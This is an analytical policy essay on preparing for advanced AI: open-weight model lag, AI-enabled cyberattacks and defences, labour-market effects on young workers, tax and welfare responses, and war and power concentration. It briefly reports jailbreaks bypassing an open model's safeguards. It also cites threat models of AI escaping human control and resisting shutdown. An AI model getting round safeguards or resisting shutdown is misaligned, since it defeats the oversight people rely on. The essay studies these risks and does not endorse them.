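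All these figures describe the past, because researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which passed one test threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. It is unclear whether that gap describes the market when the first model appeared or when the second did. The first model to pass a threshold may also have had a lucky score. Since most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, such luck could exaggerate the closed models' lead.

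Defenders have already had one head start on AI cyber capabilities, and it has ended. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3, a model anyone could download, offered similar abilities. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

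Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs independent confirmation. The buffer clearly gave defenders a head start, but finding a flaw does not mean that every hospital has fixed it. The total does not show how many systems were still vulnerable when GLM-5.3 arrived.

### What has been built and tested

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI. Their examples drew on earlier dangers that did not involve AI, and many measures were at an early stage or lacked systematic evaluation.

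In biology, most of the measures would help against any outbreak. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders and check who their customers are. Early detection networks can spot an unfamiliar disease, and governments can stockpile vaccines, antibiotics and protective equipment. Toner also lists drugs that work against many viruses and factories that can quickly increase production. Health services have long experience with several of these measures, but measures that work against natural outbreaks may not stop an attacker who has chosen a pathogen to evade them.

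Cyber defence has produced more direct results. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps researchers find unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025. The US defence research agency DARPA is funding TRACTOR, a project to translate old programs from the language C into Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, leading AI companies have worked with the government on systems to secure critical software.

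In late 2026, AISI ran a harder test of defences using Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Models had to take control of the research department's computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure, and was breached the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

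The result is worrying, but it overstates the danger to a well-run organisation. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of Windows' stronger protections. No human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed out that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. If open-weight developers take four to seven months to match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, defenders have until some time between January and April 2027 to prepare.

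The NCSC's advice would suit the hospital in the example. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists repairing flaws within hours, disconnecting old systems that nobody can repair, practising the response to an attack and keeping tested backups. Hospitals should also be able to isolate infected computers while keeping essential services running. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new, which suggests the main obstacle is getting organisations to do it.

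Platforms can use software to detect synthetic media, such as faked recordings of politicians, and developers can add watermarks that identify AI-generated material. But a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can leave the watermark out. Cameras and editing software can also certify genuine material by recording a picture's origin and any edits. This also makes it harder for a politician to dismiss a real recording as a fake. Public education may make voters more sceptical, though Bengio and colleagues say that the value of such measures depends on the community and the harm. As a last resort, a government can rerun an election, as Germany and Malawi have done after other irregularities.

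Human oversight is meant to keep essential work going when an AI system fails, and to stop AI from gradually taking over important decisions. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring a person to approve some decisions, auditing others before anyone acts on them, and protecting employees who report problems. Approval can easily become a formality. A doctor who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even if she does nothing else. People also tend to defer to automated advice. A hospital could test its oversight by slipping known errors into the recommendations and counting how many the doctors catch.

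### Who pays for resilience

Bengio and colleagues found that the money committed to resilience by early 2026 was small compared with investment in AI. AISI had awarded at most £4 million for projects to protect societal systems, in grants of up to £200,000 each. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for research on watermarks and public education. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but that money also covers causes other than technical work on AI resilience. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and pledges for the Stargate data centre project total $500 billion over four years.

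Organisations have a reason to spend too little on protection, because others share the benefits. A hospital that secures its network also protects the clinics connected to it, but pays the full cost itself. Governments can counter this with subsidies, or by promising to buy a vaccine or security tool if someone develops it. They can also make software companies liable for harm from flaws they should have fixed, which would give the companies a financial reason to fix them before an attack.

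### Whether defenders can keep up

Adaptation has two advantages over restricting AI. It preserves beneficial uses of AI, whereas removing a model's knowledge of viruses might stop a terrorist but would also hinder students and vaccine researchers. It also works however many developers there are. For example, backups can help a hospital recover from a cyberattack regardless of who trained the model used in the attack.

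Societal resilience works less well when attacking is cheaper than defending. An attacker needs only one flaw, so if a network has 100 flaws that a model can exploit and staff repair 95, the attacker can still use any of the other five. Cheap open-weight models make it easier to try them all. At the prices AISI used, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

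Defenders can search for flaws at the same prices as attackers. They also have the source code of their own software and can get early access to closed models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

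A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every customer, which favours defence. But each hospital still has to install the repair and check that it doesn't disrupt patient care, while an attacker can use a new flaw the same day. AI has made it much easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws, but it has done less to speed up repairs in places with old equipment and few technical staff.

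In October 2026, defenders faced a surge in newly disclosed critical software flaws, which some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on cyber responders as a sign that the system is working, since more people and resources are going into repairs. He expects the number of discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. Software may well end up safer, but overstretched responders are likely to miss some attacks in the meantime. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

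Biological attacks are harder to defend against than attacks on software. Software companies can release a fix within hours, but a vaccine takes months to develop, and someone has to inject it into each person. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Avoidance is therefore especially important. An attacker still needs physical materials, so screening DNA orders can stop an attack that a vaccine would come too late to prevent.

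Defensive AI can also cause harm. Criminals can use the same tools that hospitals use to find security flaws, and a system that scans public data for threats can help a government watch its critics.

### Harm that cannot be reversed

The cycle of adaptation relies on learning from failures. A hospital that recovers badly from one ransomware attack can prepare better for the next, but the cycle is unsuited to an engineered pandemic because the deaths can't be reversed. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms could become permanent if society leaves them unchecked even briefly.

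But adaptation can begin before the first disaster. DARPA started work on using AI to repair software flaws before AI tools for finding them had spread widely. Toner argued in 2025 that the world was already in the buffer period before AI that can help novices make known pathogens becomes widely available, because OpenAI's tests suggested that its models were close to having this ability.

Toner doesn't claim that this will always be enough. Very fast progress could bring several new threats within a few years, and a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous, leaving no buffer. She is also less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, since people have long dealt with criminals using new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than humans.

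Bernardi and colleagues therefore want adaptation to complement controls on developers, and Toner accepts limited controls that allow more time to adapt. She finds that many people who call for keeping AI out of the wrong hands actually want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. Such a delay would help most with capabilities that could cause irreversible harm, but it would do the most damage where defenders need the same open-weight models, as Hugging Face did in July.

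## Economic adjustment

A bookkeeper can lose her job because an AI system does her work well, and the backups and faster repairs that protect people from AI that attacks or fails won't help her. To prepare for such job losses, a government has to keep household incomes and its own finances stable while firms change how much labour they need. How hard this is depends largely on how quickly firms make that change.

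### From model capability to household income

A new model capability affects household income through several steps, any of which can slow down or fail. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical insurer with 100 claims handlers.

| Step | At the insurer | What can slow or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Automating tasks | A model can do 40 per cent of the work on claims | Staff spend the time they save on checking its answers |
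| Adoption | The insurer connects the model to its records | Old software, privacy law, fear of lawsuits |
| Demand for labour | The same claims now need 60 people | Cheaper insurance attracts more customers |
| Wages | 40 people look for similar jobs and accept lower pay | Other employers are short of staff |
| Split of income | The insurer's owners and its AI supplier keep the savings | Competition forces the insurer to cut its prices |
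| Tax revenue | The government collects less from wages and more from profits | The profits appear in another country |

Demand for labour is especially hard to predict. If lower prices brought in two thirds more claims, the insurer would need all 100 people again. Demand for insurance probably wouldn't grow that much, but demand for software or legal advice might. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) notes that AI can make junior employees more productive and still reduce the number a firm wants, because fewer of them can produce the same output.

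Households that own shares, directly or through a pension, get some of the profits back. Those without savings depend on wages, lower prices and whatever benefits the government can afford.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they did, according to Employ America, a research group. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the figure was about 18 per cent by the end of 2025. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking only about AI used to produce goods or services and began asking about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). But adoption was also growing quickly under the old wording, by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025.

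Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between 20 and 23 per cent of firms expected to be using it within six months.

Most firms are small, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of workers employed at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that the 18 per cent of firms using AI employed 32 per cent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 per cent used it. But 57 per cent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. Employees also use AI on their own initiative. In a separate survey that Allen cites, about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

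### Young workers in exposed occupations

Much of the debate about jobs concerns *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study that uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

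Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it rose by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (1 − 0.89/1.10). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

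Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms rose by about 6 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline in those occupations mainly to fewer people moving directly into jobs from outside the workforce.

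Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they compare only the most and least exposed groups, at firms with records since 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group. Adjusting for remote work reduces the difference to 15 points, and adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduces it to 9. With both adjustments and a third for interest rates, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3, so the result doesn't show that AI had no effect.

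The education adjustment is hard to interpret. It may remove the effect of something unrelated to AI that hurt young graduates, but it may also remove part of AI's own effect if AI is best at the formal knowledge that universities teach. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT's release, especially during the pandemic. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

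### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it is too early to blame AI for weak junior hiring. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely those people can do from home (the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77). Remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives firms less reason to hire and train them.

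The two economists studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated each effect separately, the junior share of new hires fell by around 5 percentage points in occupations with much higher exposure to either AI or remote work. When they estimated the two together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring towards senior staff.

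David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline in junior hiring seems to have begun about six months before ChatGPT's release. That timing points to a cause other than AI, such as remote work, but the two may reinforce each other. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work split junior office jobs into routine pieces that AI could then take over.

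When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap they had found shrank only slightly. One study measures how many young people are employed, and the other measures the junior share of new hires. The data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues also include the first half of 2026, when firms were using better models. Lambert and Schindler say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on labour markets.

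Rost and Stephany ran an experiment, which avoids the problem of separating exposed occupations from remote ones. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or required judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, managers were 0.54 points less willing to use AI in place of a junior employee for the complex work than for the standardised work. Before the experiment, they said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over two years, with juniors affected more. These are stated intentions, and managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy.

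### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI is shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should rise. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for this rise in the US government's monthly household survey, among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. It compares June to August 2026 with the same months of earlier years, because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

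The unemployment rate for young US university graduates was 7.3 per cent, between its levels of 6.3 per cent in 2022 and 7.8 per cent in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which raised the rate by nearly two points. This broader rate also did not increase significantly in 2026.

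Their findings are compatible with the Stanford study's because unemployment can stay level while graduates' careers get worse. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from the payroll data's count of young programmers.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), another analysis of the household survey, found that the decline in exposed occupations was among young workers without degrees. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in those occupations rose, but unemployment among graduates who had worked in them also rose, by 0.55 percentage points. AI or something closely associated with it therefore seems to have made it harder for some young people to start a career, but researchers do not yet agree on which ones.

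### What the evidence implies for much stronger AI

These studies measure the effects of AI as of mid-2026, when firms had only partly adopted it. Firms are already using it more. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that the median firm's monthly AI spending per employee had doubled since the end of 2025. Fairlie and Wu warn that graduates in 2027 and later could be more affected.

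Comparing exposed with less exposed occupations would also be a poor way to measure AGI's effect on employment. If AI cut employment by 30 per cent in every occupation, both groups would decline equally and the method would show no effect. A young person who can't find work in software can now look in a less exposed field, but AGI would leave far fewer such fields. The German managers' preference for people in complex work would also offer little protection once models had the judgement they now lack.

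Many economists nevertheless expect slow effects. A study by the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, described in Money, found that changes in the mix of occupations 33 months after ChatGPT's release were no more unusual than those after earlier technologies. In past waves of technology, people kept working and real wages rose because there were always tasks that machines could not do. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago says the firms that spend most on AI subscriptions are also hiring the most, according to Infobae. Fast-growing firms can afford both, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs, but it does count against the idea that firms buy AI mainly to cut staff.

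Forecasts by company leaders are a poor basis for permanent programmes. Fairlie and Wu contrast Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has since said that AI has displaced fewer workers so far than he expected. A government that had created a large permanent income scheme because of such a warning would now be raising taxes to fund it while total employment was still growing, and would find the scheme politically difficult to withdraw.

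### Wages and tax revenue as automation spreads

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has studied what would happen if machines could eventually do every task. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, a 2023 article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he describes scenarios for business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, his 2024 paper with Donghyun Suh, models work as a set of tasks that differ in complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first.

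"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" models wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. Automation lowers workers' pay by pushing them into the remaining tasks, while investment in equipment and buildings raises it by making them more productive. If automation is slow enough, wages can rise indefinitely. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, wages collapse once machines reach it. They can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Rising wages are weak evidence that a country is safe from a collapse, because they can rise for years before one happens.

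Output would keep growing in such a collapse, but more of it would go to the owners of capital, as profits, interest and rent. This matters to finance ministries because most countries rely heavily on wage taxes. The next table uses invented figures, with labour income taxed at 25 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent.

| Per 100 of national income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 60 | 40 |
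| Tax on labour income | 15 | 10 |
| Capital income | 40 | 60 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 9 |
| Total revenue | 21 | 19 |

National income would have to grow by 10.5 per cent (21/19 − 1) to keep revenue constant. The government could instead raise the tax on capital income to about 18.3 per cent, though some investors might then move their money abroad.

Workers would need much more growth than the government would. National income would have to grow by 50 per cent for workers' total income to return to 60. A government could therefore balance its budget while many households were much poorer, and it would also face more claims for benefits.

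### Policies for gradual and rapid change

The right policy depends on whether displaced workers can find other jobs.

| Policy | Pace of change it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Gradual | AI may learn the new job before the worker does |
| Wage insurance | Gradual | It helps only people who find another job |
| Automatic income support | Rapid | It is expensive if job losses last |
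| Taxes on capital income | Rapid | Capital can move abroad |
| Taxes on automated work | Rapid | They discourage useful AI and are hard to define |
| Public wealth fund | Rapid | It takes years to build |

Retraining works best when it makes people more flexible. Rost and Stephany cite research that found workers with broader skills were more likely to move into occupations less exposed to automation. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost income when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If a clerk who earned £32,000 found work at £24,000, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay her £4,000 a year, perhaps for two years. This would give her a reason to accept the job quickly and learn new skills in it. The United States has run such a scheme for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition.

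Neither policy helps if AI can do the next job too. People would then need income that does not depend on work, and the government would need revenue that does not depend on wages. One possible source is a tax on automated work, but it is unclear what would count. The insurer's model replaces staff, while a hospital might use the same model to summarise notes that nobody had time to read. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, would be easier to measure but would tax both uses the same way. A firm could also avoid it by running an open-weight model on its own computers. A tax on profits would not require officials to decide which uses of AI replace workers.

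A public wealth fund invests on behalf of citizens and can pay them a share of the returns, as Alaska's oil-funded scheme does. A country of 10 million people would need a fund of £250 billion to pay each person £1,000 a year from returns of 4 per cent. If it saved £10 billion a year and reinvested all the returns, it would take almost 18 years to build that fund. A government that waited for rapid job losses before starting a fund would be far too late, unless AI companies gave it shares or a law required them to.

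### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas for superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that the paper proposed a public wealth fund, safety-net programmes that respond quickly and faster development of the electricity grid. Noqta's *OpenAI Proposes a 'New Deal' for the Superintelligence Era* (2026) reports that the paper also proposed taxes on robots and a 32-hour working week. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the proposals as a way to start a conversation, and by June the company had received more than 400 responses.

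*OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its policy paper while facing stronger competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Goldman (2026) reports that critics called the paper's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI would benefit from several of them. Its data centres need electricity, and a public fund that bought shares in AI companies would help raise the price of those shares. Debating how to share the proceeds of superintelligence also means assuming that companies will build it. But a wealth fund or a higher tax on capital could be good policy, and either could cost OpenAI's shareholders money if the government designed it without the company's help.

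Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (October 2025) sorts policy ideas by the scale of disruption. It lists training grants for nearly all scenarios, help for displaced workers and taxes on computing or tokens for moderate scenarios, and national wealth funds for the fastest scenarios. This resembles Korinek's approach of planning for several futures at once. Anthropic itself would have to pay a token tax, so the list is not simply self-serving. Still, the company presented these as ideas for further research, which is a much weaker commitment than supporting a particular bill.

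### Measures triggered by labour-market data

Governments can prepare for job losses from AI without choosing a forecast by passing laws that take effect only when economic data cross a set threshold. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment is high enough. A similar law for AI might subsidize first jobs when the share of young people in work stays three percentage points below its recent average for two quarters, and end the subsidy when the share recovers. If the job losses never came, the government would have spent very little.

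The evidence from 2026 shows how easily lawmakers could choose the wrong trigger. Graduate unemployment rises every June, so a rule that compared June with April would be triggered every year. The Census Bureau changed its question about AI in November 2025, which would have disrupted any rule based on AI adoption. A problem confined to people in their early twenties might not show up in total unemployment, because they make up less than a tenth of workers in the ADP sample. It would not show up in layoffs or benefit claims either, because firms are mainly failing to hire people who have never had a job. A better law would use several measures, including hiring rates by age and labour's share of national income.

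An ordinary recession can also set off a trigger. This hardly matters for income support, since people who lose their jobs in a recession need money too. It matters more for a tax on AI, which would fall on the wrong firms if remote work or high interest rates had caused the job losses. Governments therefore have better reason to automate payments than taxes.

Sarma and colleagues object to tying automatic responses to signs of AI progress. Their objection is weaker for payments triggered by a fall in employment, because that fall is itself the harm the payments address. It still applies to the choice of what support to offer. For example, a subsidy for hiring juniors would help during a slowdown in hiring but would waste money if AI could do everything a junior might learn to do.

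The payment system must also exist before payments are triggered. In 2020 many American states struggled to pay unemployment benefits on time because their computer systems were old and claims rose suddenly. A government can test its system beforehand by enrolling people, checking bank details and making a small payment.

### Countries without a frontier developer

The profits from AI will often arise outside the country that loses the jobs, but most proposals for taxing AI assume that both happen in the same place. The Philippines has more than a million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, much of it for foreign companies. If an American bank replaced its Manila call centre with AI, the Philippines would lose the wages, and the savings would go to the bank and its AI supplier, neither of which the Philippine government could tax.

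Suppose again that labour's share of a country's output falls from 60 to 40 per cent, but half of the 20 points that move to capital go to foreign companies that pay no tax there. In this invented example, revenue falls from 21 to 17.5, a larger drop than before, and output would have to grow by 20 per cent to restore it.

Poorer countries have some protection because fewer of their people do office work. The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income ones. But Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies that found a relative decline in online job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. The decline was not significantly larger for junior posts than for senior ones, so policies aimed only at young people may be too narrow.

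A country without a frontier developer can charge value-added tax on AI services that its residents buy from abroad, as many countries do for other digital services. The tax would not apply to an American bank that buys its AI in the United States. Local firms could keep more of the gains at home by running open-weight models, and workers would benefit if those firms expanded. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index includes measures of the skills and infrastructure a country would need to do this.

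The government could also invest in foreign AI companies, so that its income would rise if those companies took over its citizens' work. Norway's oil fund already owns shares in companies around the world. A country that depends on outsourced office work would have to buy such shares with ordinary taxes, which would be easier while its call centres still employed people.

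## War, concentrated power and the moral status of AI

A country that buys shares in foreign AI companies relies on peace and on the companies' home governments respecting its property. Making AI safe would not guarantee either. A model that does exactly what its users ask could help one state disarm another, or help a ruler stay in power without anyone else's support. Some AI systems might also come to have interests that deserve protection.

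In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that governments should prepare for such problems before AGI arrives. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into about a decade.
2. At that speed, people would face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse.
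3. Some of these decisions would come before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to help with them, or would need agreements that are possible only while power is still spread out.
4. Preparation therefore cannot consist of alignment alone, meaning the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

### A century of progress in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models increases 2.5 times and each unit of it does ten times as much work. AI's contribution is small at first, but once it matches that of human researchers, total effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

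Research progress grows more slowly than research effort because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 1,000-fold increase in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI's research effort increases fivefold a year. Over a decade, it would grow almost ten million-fold (5¹⁰), nearly 1,000 times the 10,000-fold increase required. Growth would be much faster if AI also improved its own software in a self-sustaining loop, which they consider about as likely as not.

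This margin is smaller than it looks, because extra thinking can't speed up steps that don't depend on thinking. If a tenth of the time it takes to develop a drug goes on trials that nobody can shorten, development can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold acceleration, so at most a tenth of the work could stay at its old speed.

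MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, run many at once and replace some with simulations. They add that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine made no progress. This supports a high average rate of progress, but it doesn't show that the most disruptive technologies would arrive early, because some of them, such as drone armies, need factories as well as ideas.

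Their forecast also depends on AI being able to replace researchers, which it can't yet do. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests useful.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by imagining the century after 1925 running ten times faster. In their scenario, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

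As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, institutions can also slow a technology down, but armies and AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of society. The second premise is therefore more convincing for weapons and political power than for everyday life.

### Whether aligned AI could solve the rest

Many people who expect superintelligence think everything depends on alignment. In their view, AI will take over if alignment fails, whatever else people have done to prepare, and if alignment succeeds, people can ask the superintelligence to solve their remaining problems.

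MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search much faster. But a group could seize a country using AI far less capable than superintelligence, and would then control any superintelligence that came later. Treaties and new institutions can also take years to negotiate, even with very good advice.

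Some agreements are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose two states are racing for superintelligence, one with an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other with 20 per cent, and the winner will control everything. They could agree in advance to split the world's resources 80 to 20. If both states value resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less, a certain 80 per cent is worth 0.89 to the leader, compared with 0.80 for the gamble. The weaker state gets 0.45 instead of 0.20. Both gain, but once either has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

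The winner could also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such promises credible, though they hope AI could eventually help enforce them.

Someone could accept all this and still think alignment deserves nearly all the effort. Whether they are right depends partly on how likely alignment is to succeed. In the table below, which uses invented probabilities, a good future requires both that alignment succeeds and that people then use AI well.

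| Chance that alignment succeeds | Chance that people then use AI well | Gain from raising the first chance by 10 points | Gain from raising the second by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 50% | 5 points | 9 points |

Someone pessimistic about alignment therefore has good reason to concentrate on it, provided that more work would help, while an optimist should put more into treaties and laws. Cost matters too, and the two kinds of work often need different people. A constitutional lawyer working on emergency powers, for example, can't easily switch to machine learning.

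### RAND's five national security problems

War is one of the dangers that alignment alone would not remove. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes what such systems could lead to.

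| Problem | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One state suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its rival unable to strike back |
| Systemic shifts | Widespread use of AGI changes what wins wars, for example by making forces easier to find or large numbers more valuable than precision |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI guides people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons |
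| Artificial entities | An AI system acts independently in the world and may resist attempts to turn it off |
| Instability | The race for AGI causes a conflict, whatever AGI turns out to be able to do |

A state can lead in one of these areas but not another. Mitre points out that, historically, adopting a military technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) likewise distinguishes between temporary gains from an early lead in AGI and advantages that reinforce themselves.

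### How fear of a decisive lead could start a war

A state might attack because it expects to be defenceless later. If it rates the harm from war now at 20 and the harm from being disarmed by its rival at 100, it has reason to attack once it puts the chance of being disarmed above 20 per cent, even if its estimates are wrong. If the rival sees this, it may hide its laboratories or prepare to strike first, and either response would confirm the first state's fears.

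*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on how serious the danger is. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI could make a nuclear-armed state defenceless. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all its opponent's weapons on the first attempt, without having tested the plan in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller of RAND replies that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so enough fear of a first strike could provoke a war even if such a strike were impossible.

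A RAND exercise gives this some support. Smith and colleagues report that players' views about the advantage of being first to reach AGI influenced how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis more dangerous. But players know that no one will die, and real leaders may be more cautious.

Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, because it would shorten the period in which states have to guess at each other's abilities. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but racing rivals have good reason to keep secrets. A fast, secret race would leave states guessing at each other's abilities and still carry the danger Brundage describes.

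### The AGI Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. Under this strategy, the country would make the AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

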